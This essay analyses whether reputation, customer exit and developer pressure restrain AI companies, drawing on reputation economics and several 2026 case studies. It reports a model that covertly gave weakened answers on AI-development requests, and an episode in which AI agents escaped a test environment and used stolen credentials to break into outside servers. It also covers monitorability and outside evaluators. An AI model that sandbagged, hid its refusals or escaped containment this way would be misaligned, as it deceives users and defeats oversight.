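# Developer trust and reputation as an informal check on AI companies

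## Who the developers are and what an informal check is

AI companies train advanced AI models and sell them to people and businesses, who can complain, switch to a competitor or stop buying. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, that gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI and did not tell the user. Researchers and software developers protested within hours, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had apologised and decided to make the limits visible. Do the people who build on an AI company's models, or buy from it, restrain its choices on safety and ethics?

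Law and regulators leave AI companies largely free to decide when to release a model, which requests it should refuse, how much to publish about its tests and which customers to turn away. How much influence customers have over these decisions depends a good deal on which customers they are. A sceptic would expect them to have little, since protesting is easy and most people go on using a product that works.

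### Four groups

Writers on AI policy often use "developer" to mean a firm that trains models. Here the word has its older meaning of a person or firm that builds software with an AI company's models or on another company's platform. Developers are one of several sources of outside pressure on AI companies, and the others apply it in different ways.

Individual consumers use a chatbot or an app, free or by subscription, and each brings in little revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the annualised revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $50 billion (annualised revenue is roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve). If a million subscribers paying $20 a month all cancelled, the company would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.5% of that revenue. The consumer share is also shrinking. OpenAI began 2026 with about 60%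 of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, but by August business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Journalists and investors do pay attention, however, when many consumers leave at once.

Developers pay for each request their software sends to a company's model through its API, so their bills grow with their own businesses. One developer who changes supplier can take along thousands of end users, many of whom never knew whose model they were using. Developers also notice changes early, because their programs break or get worse. Goldman reported that earlier in 2026, many developers complained after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its coding agent, in ways they said made it worse. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports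 that users of Anthropic's enterprise product who do not write code average under $75 a month, so people who write code probably account for much of the heavier spending at the company.

Open-source maintainers look after software that anyone may copy, use and change under its licence. Many of them pay AI companies nothing, but they have influence because others build on their work. AI companies train and run models with open-source tools, and outsiders write much of the code that connects a model to databases, editors and other programs. A maintainer can drop support for a company's product or relicense a project, releasing later versions under stricter terms. Maintainers and users can also start a fork, an independent continuation of a project from a copy of its code. A fork is a serious threat to a company that controls an open-source project, because protesters can keep developing the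 product without the company. They cannot fork a model like Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its parameters.

Business and government buyers sign contracts, some of them very large, and many first carry out a vendor review, a formal check of the supplier's security, legal terms and conduct. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives an idea of how much revenue such buyers bring in. The company's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Total revenue for those months was about $33 billion, the sum of $16.3 billion for the first half and the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz (2026) gives for the third quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Each of the five therefore brought in about $1.7 billion on average, as much as nine million people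 paying $20 a month over those nine months. According to Rijo, 11,900 customers topped $100,000.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also compete with Anthropic for users. A business that buys Claude there deals with the cloud firm as well as with Anthropic, so its complaints may reach Anthropic less directly. The cloud firms have more leverage over Anthropic than any ordinary customer does.

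The groups overlap. An engineer who pays for a chatbot at home may also advise an employer on which model to buy, so a grievance about a $20 subscription can affect a contract worth hundreds of times as much.

### Informal checks, exit and voice

An informal check restrains conduct without law, contract enforcement or a regulator. Anthropic's corporate structure, by contrast, includes formal checks. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. These checks may not be strong, and Mowshowitz reads the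 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A developer has no comparable legal standing, but doesn't need it to cancel an API account.

Governments can apply both informal and legal pressure. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This pressure was informal to the extent that the government was acting as a large customer declining to buy. The Department of War also used its legal power to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the court fight that followed.

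Informal checks work largely through reputation, which is what outsiders expect a company to do based on what they know of its past conduct. A customer who trusts a company relies on that expectation without checking it.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what disappointed customers do. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the firm money but gives its managers little idea of what went wrong. Customers who complain explain the problem, though managers can more easily ignore them. Customers who can easily leave often don't bother to complain, yet managers take a complaint more seriously when they believe the customer could leave. Hirschman defined loyalty as an attachment that keeps customers from leaving at once and so gives complaints time to work. He expected voice to matter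 most where a few buyers account for a large share of sales, which fits Anthropic's five largest customers far better than its subscribers.

Hirschman also saw that exit can fail when competing firms share the same fault. Their unhappy customers switch between them, and each firm gains about as many as it loses. A customer who objects to something that every leading AI company does cannot fix it by switching companies.

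His theory was mainly about customers and the members of organizations such as clubs. *Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on research into employment, points out that he did not use it to explain how employees behave inside firms. Employees can restrain an AI company, and Anthropic told investors that they might leave if they came to feel it was not living up to its values. But employees have inside knowledge and a job to lose, so their influence works differently from a customer's or a developer's.

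*Extending the Hirschman Model*, which draws on consumers' stories of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, adds retaliation, avoidance and holding grudges to exit and voice. Avoidance is easy to miss because a developer who keeps an existing product on a company's model but builds the next one elsewhere will not appear in any count of cancellations.

### Trust in the product and trust in the company

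A customer can trust a product's reliability without trusting the company's conduct, or the reverse. Trusting a product's reliability means expecting it to keep working as it has so far. Trusting a company's conduct means expecting it to behave well where customers cannot watch it, for instance by reporting its safety tests honestly or holding back a model it believes to be dangerous.

Many of business customers' worries are about reliability. Among the risks in Anthropic's prospectus, Rijo highlights fabricated outputs, changing usage limits and the retirement of older models that customers have built their work on. Dealing with all of these makes a company a better supplier, but it doesn't make the company more careful about what it releases.

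Sales figures don't separate the two kinds of trust. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its recent standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors', and also mentions problems with data retention. If that is right, customers were mostly judging the product, although the quarter began about three weeks after the protest over Fable 5 and the timing alone could suggest that they were punishing the company.

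Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters, which notify the user, oversensitive and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose them. It saw the limits on AI development work as the damaging part. A visible filter that misfires wastes some of a developer's time, but if the limits are hidden, the developer has to wonder whether they caused each poor answer.

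### When pressure counts as a constraint

Pressure constrains a company only if it changes a decision the company would otherwise have made. Loud protest does not meet this standard by itself, and neither do several common company responses. An apology may leave the decision in force. A delay gives customers the same decision later unless the company does something different with the extra time. A change of wording alters only how the company describes a practice.

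In June 2026, Anthropic apologized and changed how it handled flagged requests, but it kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. By the standard above, the protest constrained how Anthropic enforced its policy but not the policy itself. This conclusion is fairly secure because Anthropic explained why it had originally chosen hidden limits. It said it could target them more narrowly and so release the model sooner with few false alarms.

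It is usually harder to know what a company would have done otherwise. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the results. These incentives often favour the same research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful, which gave companies good reason to adopt it whether or not customers cared about safety. A company may also act on its own values. Delaney and colleagues left these out of their analysis, but noted that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies they studied.

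The opposite difficulty is that some pressure works in advance. A company that expects an outcry may abandon a plan before anyone outside hears of it, leaving no reversal to observe. Companies plainly consider how customers will react. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts. But lawyers draft the risk section of a prospectus to cover every plausible loss, so listing a risk is weak evidence that it changed a decision. In this case, Anthropic went to court rather than give way.

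### What has to hold for pressure to work

Customers or developers can change a company's decision only if someone outside the company first notices the conduct. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits itself, in a paragraph of the 319-page system card for Fable 5, the document published with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits another reader, Jonathon Ready, with highlighting the passage. If Anthropic had left it out, users would have found it very hard to work out what was happening from the answers alone.

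The people who notice must also care and want something better, and not every customer does. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, and those customers are unlikely to campaign for stricter enforcement.

Developers must also be able to act, which depends on their switching cost, meaning the money, time and risk of changing suppliers. A firm that already uses several competing suppliers (known as multi-homing) can shift its spending quickly. A firm that has built and tested everything around a single model may stay even if it is angry with the supplier.

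These conditions compound. Suppose that half of a company's customers hear about something it did, half of those object, and half of the objectors could realistically leave. At most one customer in eight will go, and the departures must still matter to the company, either in revenue or in something else it values, such as its standing with recruits or investors. Losing one in eight would be more serious if they included two of the five largest buyers than if they all had free accounts.

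The final condition is that reputational memory lasts, meaning that a company's past conduct continues to affect what customers and developers do now. This gives the company reason to consider their reaction before it decides, rather than waiting for complaints. If managers expect the people who left in anger to return within a month, they can treat the episode as a small, temporary setback and make the same choice next time.

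## When a company has reason to protect its reputation

A company's incentive to keep a promise to its customers depends on what it would gain by breaking the promise and what it would later lose. Economists have studied this tradeoff closely, mostly for ordinary goods whose quality buyers can judge only after paying.

### Why future profit keeps a firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. One of their examples is the taste of a hamburger, which a judge would struggle to measure. An AI company's promise to test its models carefully is similar, because most customers cannot check the testing and "carefully" is hard to define in a contract.

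They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers know which firm made each product. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, the rest find out before their next purchase, never forget it and never again pay that firm for high quality.

Even customers like these cannot keep every firm honest. If competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, the firm earns nothing extra on future sales. It then loses nothing when its customers leave, and it does better to sell one batch of shoddy goods at the full price. It stays honest only if the continuing profit from honest sales is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating, with later profits counting for less. Klein and Leffler compared the extra amount customers pay above cost to "protection money". By this argument, a price war among AI companies would weaken their reason to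 behave well, because each would have less future profit to lose.

High profits normally attract new firms, and the competition drives profits back down. Klein and Leffler argued that in this case firms compete by spending on things that would be worth little to anyone else, such as a logo or an advertising campaign, until the extra profit is only a normal return on that spending. The spending works as collateral because the firm loses what it spent if it ruins its name. An AI company that spends heavily on becoming known for safety offers customers this kind of collateral.

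Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the premium on good products also repays firms for building a reputation. His earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the premium as the interest rate per period multiplied by the cost a firm would save by dropping to the lowest quality on the market.

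Suppose a good product costs $100 to make, the worst legal version costs $60, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The premium is 10% of the $40 difference, or $4, so the good product sells for $104. A firm that cheats once by selling the worst version at that price, then quits, makes $44. An honest firm makes $4 now and $4 in every later period, which is also worth $44 today, so any smaller premium would make cheating more profitable. A newcomer with no reputation must first sell its $100 product for $60, and the later premiums are a 10% return on the $40 it gave up.

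Shapiro found that the premium has to be larger when customers are slow to notice a fall in quality or to change their minds, or when a feature is hard to observe even after purchase. He gave safety as an example of such a feature. If customers in the invented market noticed only one lapse in ten, the premium would have to be $40, and many of them would probably buy the cheap version instead. Legal minimum standards reduce the premium, so regulation can make reputation work better as well as substitute for it. A rule that raised the cost of the worst legal version from $60 to $80 would halve what a firm could save by cheating, and so halve the premium.

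### A simple condition

The core of both arguments fits into one line. A company that cares only about profit keeps a promise if

G ≤ p × s × M × A

- G is the gain from breaking the promise, such as the profit from releasing a model before its safety tests are complete.
- p is the chance that outsiders notice and blame the company.
- s is the share of profit that leaves with departing customers.
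- M is the company's yearly profit.
- A is the present value of $1 a year for as long as the customers stay away. It equals (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r, where T is the number of years of absence and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company demands for waiting.

A hypothetical company makes $10bn a year and would lose 5% of that if customers blamed it for breaking a promise. With a 50% chance of blame and a 10% discount rate, the expected loss is about $59m if the customers return after three months and about $622m if they stay away for three years.

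Now suppose that breaking the promise would bring in $100m. If customers return after three months, the company has reason to keep its word only when the chance of blame is at least 85%. If they stay away for three years, a chance of about 8% is enough.

Klein and Leffler assumed that customers always notice, all leave and never return. If this company's customers behaved that way, it would lose $100bn, about 1,700 times the loss in the three-month case. The argument that reputation disciplines firms is sound under those assumptions, but the discipline weakens the further real customers fall short of them.

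For an AI company, M should be the income from customers minus the costs the company would save if they left. Losing customers does not recover the money already spent on training a model, so a company can report an overall loss and still be much worse off if its customers leave.

The table shows how the expected loss changes when one term changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the invented company | Customers return after three months | Customers return after three years |
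|---|---|---|
| No change | $59m | $622m |
| Chance of blame falls from 50% to 10% | $12m | $124m |
| Share of profit lost rises from 5% to 10% | $118m | $1,243m |
| Discount rate rises from 10% to 20% | $56m | $527m |

A company can influence most of these terms. It can lower p by publishing less about its tests or making promises too vague to break visibly, lower s by making its product hard to leave, and shorten T with an apology, a partial reversal or a discount. It has less control over the discount rate, which depends on the cost of capital and how urgently the company needs cash, but that rate hardly matters when customers come back quickly.

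A company that wants people to trust it can also raise p by publishing precise commitments and letting outsiders check them, or raise s by making it easy for customers to move their work elsewhere. Such steps give customers a reason to believe its promises because they make breaking them more expensive.

### How reputation fails with rational customers

Several results in game theory show that reputation can fail as a check on a company even when customers draw the correct conclusions from everything they see.

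Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a firm that serves a long line of customers, each of whom buys once. The firm may be committed, meaning it always behaves in the same way, or it may be an ordinary firm that maximises profit. Customers do not know which type it is, and they never see its conduct directly. They see only public signals, such as whether a product works. Any signal can follow any conduct, so even a careful firm's product can fail, but a long enough series of signals would reveal how the firm behaves.

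Under these assumptions, an ordinary firm cannot forever maintain a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interest in a one-off sale. Once customers are nearly certain that a firm is committed, one bad signal barely changes their minds. Suppose incidents are twice as likely at a careless company as at a careful one. An incident would lower a customer's confidence that the company is careful from 50% to 33%, but from 99% only to about 98%. A trusted firm can therefore commit one small lapse, and then another, with almost no damage to its reputation each time. But the lapses add up, and customers almost surely learn eventually what sort of firm they are dealing with. If customers could see the firm's conduct directly, a single lapse would expose it, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely.

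The theorem does not specify when a reputation must disappear. A firm still building its reputation may behave well for a long time, and Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain why a sufficiently patient one has a strong incentive to do so. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about an AI company that customers already trust than about a new one. An established company could shorten a safety review or drop one test from a long list, and outsiders could not tell the effect from bad luck. Cripps and colleagues suggested that a lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the firm. In AI, a new chief executive or a stock-market listing might do this, because it would give customers who had stopped watching a reason to start again.

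*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) instead assumes that customers see the firm's conduct accurately, but only for the last few periods. As Mailath and Samuelson describe the model, an opportunistic firm behaves well until its visible record is clean, cuts quality to the minimum, and then slowly rebuilds its reputation. Customers who can see a recent lapse know that the firm is opportunistic, but they trust it more and more as it rebuilds because they expect it to keep behaving fairly well until the lapse drops out of view. Customers who arrive just after the lapse drops out of view bear the loss when the firm cuts quality again.

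Mailath and Samuelson also analyze a simpler related model, in which customers see only the previous period and believe that the firm is at least as likely to be good as opportunistic. An opportunistic firm always cheats after a good period and cheats half the time after a bad one. Over the long run it cheats in two periods out of three, yet its reputation never disappears for good. A short record thus allows reputation to last but makes it much less effective at preventing cheating. In these models, customers see nothing from before a fixed cut-off, whereas real memories usually fade gradually.

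Firms can also tamper with the record. In Pei (2023), *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, an opportunistic firm can cheaply erase evidence of bad conduct, as a seller might pay a customer to delete a review. Customers can see what remains but not how much was erased. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good conduct unless it is very long, so trust builds slowly. Pei shows that for a firm with a long expected life, this delay removes nearly all the benefit of building a reputation, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunists. A public pledge never to erase anything helps little if customers have any doubt that the firm will honour it.

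AI companies run most of their own safety tests and write their own system cards, so they decide much of what enters the record, though they cannot delete newspaper articles. Even the oldest have short histories compared with a bank or an aircraft maker. By Pei's reasoning, customers have grounds to discount a clean record even if the company has hidden nothing.

### How well the argument fits AI companies

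Fast growth can both strengthen and weaken a company's reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm with growing demand has more future sales to lose and so needs a smaller premium to stay honest. If the invented company's profit doubled every year, the expected loss from a three-year absence would rise from $622m to about $1.4bn. But they also noted that cheating is more profitable when new customers who don't know about past cheating keep arriving, and a fast-growing company has many such customers.

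Growth also makes losses hard to see. At the 45% rate that Anthropic recorded in the third quarter of 2026, a company makes up a 5% loss of revenue in about two weeks. Its revenue is still lower than it would have been, but managers who look only at total sales may conclude that the protest cost them nothing. On balance, growth strengthens the incentive to protect a reputation at a company whose customers remember grievances for a long time, and probably weakens it at one whose customers come back quickly.

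The gain from breaking a promise can be very large in AI because the companies are racing each other. Anthropic said it hid some of Fable 5's limits partly so that it could release the model sooner. If an early release raised the invented company's profit by 7% for one year, the $700m gain would exceed the expected loss even from a three-year absence. A company that expected an early lead to bring in customers for many years would estimate a much larger gain.

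A race could also shorten the period that managers care about. Klein and Leffler pointed out that reputation cannot work if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale. The firm will cheat on that sale, so customers will not pay for quality. The firm then has nothing to protect in the sale before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. A company that believed it would soon be too far ahead to need anyone's trust would be in a similar position. But nobody knows when or whether that will happen, and a company can still have reason to protect its reputation when the end date is uncertain.

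If rivals behave similarly, customers gain little by switching and s is small. A single company with visibly better conduct could change this for all of them. Blame can also spread. Klein and Leffler observed that when customers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. The same could happen if a serious AI accident convinced the public that AI in general was dangerous. Other companies would then suffer for one company's mistake, and each would have too little reason to prevent accidents.

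The most serious mismatch concerns who is harmed. In the models of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro, the victim of cheating is the customer, who leaves out of self-interest. Many of the dangers that AI safeguards address fall on people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients may never have paid the AI company anything, so they have no purchases to withdraw. The company's customers, who may have had excellent service throughout, will leave only if they care about the patients or fear for their own reputations.

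Some customers may even prefer the riskier conduct. A safeguard that protects outsiders can also block harmless requests, so a company that weakens it may gain users. The term s would then be negative, meaning the company would profit if customers learned what it had done.

The size of the harm affects the condition only where it makes customers angrier. Suppose that the invented company could gain $100m by skipping a test, that its customers would return after three months, and that skipping the test would do $5bn of expected damage to outsiders. It would compare the $100m gain with a $59m loss and skip the test. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, and a large enough disaster could do more damage than that.

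Reputation should therefore work best against failures that users experience themselves. Delaney and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2024. They thought training on human feedback protected a company's reputation because it made chatbots less likely to offend people. They saw less reputational benefit in methods for supervising much more capable future systems, such as having two models debate before a human judge, because these methods were not yet developed enough to help with products already on sale.

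### Contracts, investors and staff

A defender of informal checks can fairly reply that an AI company risks more than lost sales. A company trying to sign long contracts, raise money and hire scarce researchers depends on several groups, and they may remember its conduct for longer than a casual subscriber does.

Contracts affect how long customers stay away. A business that leaves in anger may come back after three months, but if it signs a three-year contract with a competitor when it leaves, most of its spending is gone for three years. In the invented example, this raises the loss from $59m to $622m. The effect depends on timing, since a customer already under contract with the company cannot easily leave until that contract ends.

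The company's long-term commitments add to what it could lose. Klein and Leffler counted long contracts with suppliers as collateral if a firm cannot easily get out of them. An AI company that has agreed to rent computing power for years must keep paying after customers leave, unless it can pass the capacity on to someone else.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies with a good reputation for safety to attract talented staff and customers more easily. They offered this as a probable incentive and did not measure it, but even a small effect would matter. If the invented company had a $5bn wage bill and needed to pay 2% more for a year to keep its researchers, that would cost $100m. At a 50% chance of blame, this adds $50m to the expected loss, nearly doubling the three-month figure.

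Losses to investors are easier to overstate, because a fall in the company's value after a scandal mostly reflects the profits that investors expect it to lose, and the condition already counts those. The fall is an additional cost mainly when the company must soon raise money by selling shares at the lower price.

These groups also restrain a company only when they dislike what it is doing. An investor who wants the company to beat its competitors may welcome an early release, and so may a researcher who owns shares.

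## What outsiders can see of a company's conduct

Customers can notice some kinds of company conduct more easily than others. A developer sees a price rise on the next bill, soon runs into a lower usage limit, and can compare new terms with the old ones. Changes in quality are harder to detect, because a model can answer the same request well one day and badly the next even when the company has changed nothing. Companies make most safety decisions internally, where customers cannot see them.

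| Conduct | Who can see it without the company's help | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, usage limits and terms | Every customer, almost at once | Why the company changed them |
| Model quality | Heavy users, after many requests | Whether a decline is real, and whether the company intended it |
| Safety testing | Staff; outsiders can run their own tests after release | Which tests the company skipped or left out of its reports |
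| Training data | Staff; occasionally a writer who recognises copied text | What else the company used, and with whose permission |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Staff, and anyone an accident harms | How often things go wrong |
| Treatment of staff | Staff | Whether a departure had anything to do with safety |

### How noise misdirects blame

Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests and a developer sends it 100 a day. The developer will see an average of five failures a day, but on about one day in eight there will be eight or more by chance. If the true failure rate rose to 8%, a typical day would look like an unlucky day under the old rate. The developer could probably spot the change by counting failures for a week, but few people do this. A firm sending 10,000 requests a day would see failures jump from about 500 to about 800 and could be sure that something had changed, though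 it could not tell why.

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse, and some concluded that Anthropic was weakening it on purpose. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It blamed three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This bug affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers. The other two interfered with how the model picked its next word, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

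About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages tended to go to the same place as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

By this account, quality had fallen, as users said, but not for the reason they suspected. They could not check the explanation themselves because most of the evidence was in Anthropic's systems. Their suspicion was not foolish, since nine months later the company did release a model that gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests.

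Mistaken blame also weakens a company's reason to behave well. The hypothetical company in the previous section faced a 50% chance of blame if it broke its promise and, implicitly, no chance if it kept the promise. If customers would blame it 20% of the time even when it was innocent, breaking the promise would raise the chance of blame by only 30 percentage points. The expected loss from breaking the promise, if customers stayed away for three years, would then fall from $622m to $373m.

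### What companies choose to publish

Because companies write their own system cards, readers cannot distinguish a test that a company left out from one that it never ran.

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton track how much AI companies disclose about their models and practices. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, the model itself and its effects after release. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

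The website gives an average score of 41, which is 17 points lower than in 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts the average at 40. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. Scores fell partly because the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. But companies also cooperated less. All nine companies scored in both years prepared a report for the researchers in 2024, but Anthropic and the French company Mistral did not do so in 2025.

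There is some sign that customers influence how open companies are. The four companies that sell only to businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the others for openness about how they build their models. Business buyers may be asking for this information, though four companies are a small group and may differ in other ways. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and finds little sign of industry-wide incentives. If customers in general rewarded openness, such low and widely scattered scores would be surprising. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by describing careless tests in full.

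### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims, but they usually see only what the company lets them see. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Representative Casar's office objected that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs.

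OpenAI let two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the break-in. Their report, published in late August, showed outsiders how large the attack had been. But they called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR also listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, as Casar pointed out in a follow-up letter to the company.

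Other outsiders were already finding signs of a pattern. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who had investigated the hijacking of a German website and thought OpenAI had known about it by June. The senator asked when the company had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That would let them see much more, but an evaluator that works by invitation still has to consider whether it will be invited back if its findings are harsh.

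### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can inform outsiders by leaking, by resigning in public or by working with evaluators as part of their jobs. In 2024, OpenAI employees objected to non-disparagement agreements under which they could have lost their shares for criticising the company. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI then said it would release past employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but said that staff might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

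On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust their work required.

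The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking information for a press article about a new and supposedly less monitorable design behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also described each case:

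- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation while the work went on, and he had tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said he had coordinated this with board members and top executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. In his account, OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
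- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denied firing the three employees for their views. In a statement on 9 October, it said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety researchers talk openly with people elsewhere. The research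 leader added that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a company can find real breaches of its rules and still enforce them more strictly against people who work closely with its evaluators. To judge that, an outsider would need the messages, the policies in force at the time and some record of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep such material private. But whichever account is correct, employees who believe that contact with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. The three wrote that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak, though they are not neutral witnesses.

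Coverage of the dismissals gives no figures for cancelled subscriptions, lost contracts or developers moving to a competitor. The recorded pressure came from politicians. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on models in place until independent oversight exists. A weak customer reaction would not be surprising, because customers would have had to choose between two accounts of a personnel matter that did not change the product.

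### Incident databases and company filings

Some conduct becomes public only after it has hurt somebody. Several organisations keep databases of such incidents, drawn largely from news reports. Companies with shares registered in the United States must also describe their material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. These filings might be more reliable than voluntary reports because companies can be held legally liable for misleading statements.

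Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count*, 2026) tested how well companies' filings reflect actual harm. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. A human coder checked samples of both and agreed closely with the results. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident, so they could check whether the company had ever told investors about that type of risk.

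In 950 cases, about half, the company did not mention the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. It mentioned the risk both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. Companies reported 33 of the incidents themselves. Even these figures overstate disclosure, because a vague warning about a type of risk counted although it contained no information about the particular failure.

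Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned in its filings of the first type of risk but not the second. The overall undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies still omitted 96% of the harms to society that occurred from 2024 onwards.

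Companies describe harms that could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales, and tend to leave out harms to people who have no way to make them pay, which is close to what the economics of reputation would predict. However, Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs, so they could not rule out that some companies had lost money over a harm without disclosing it. Incident databases also omit whatever journalists miss. The filings covered only registered companies, which excluded OpenAI, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

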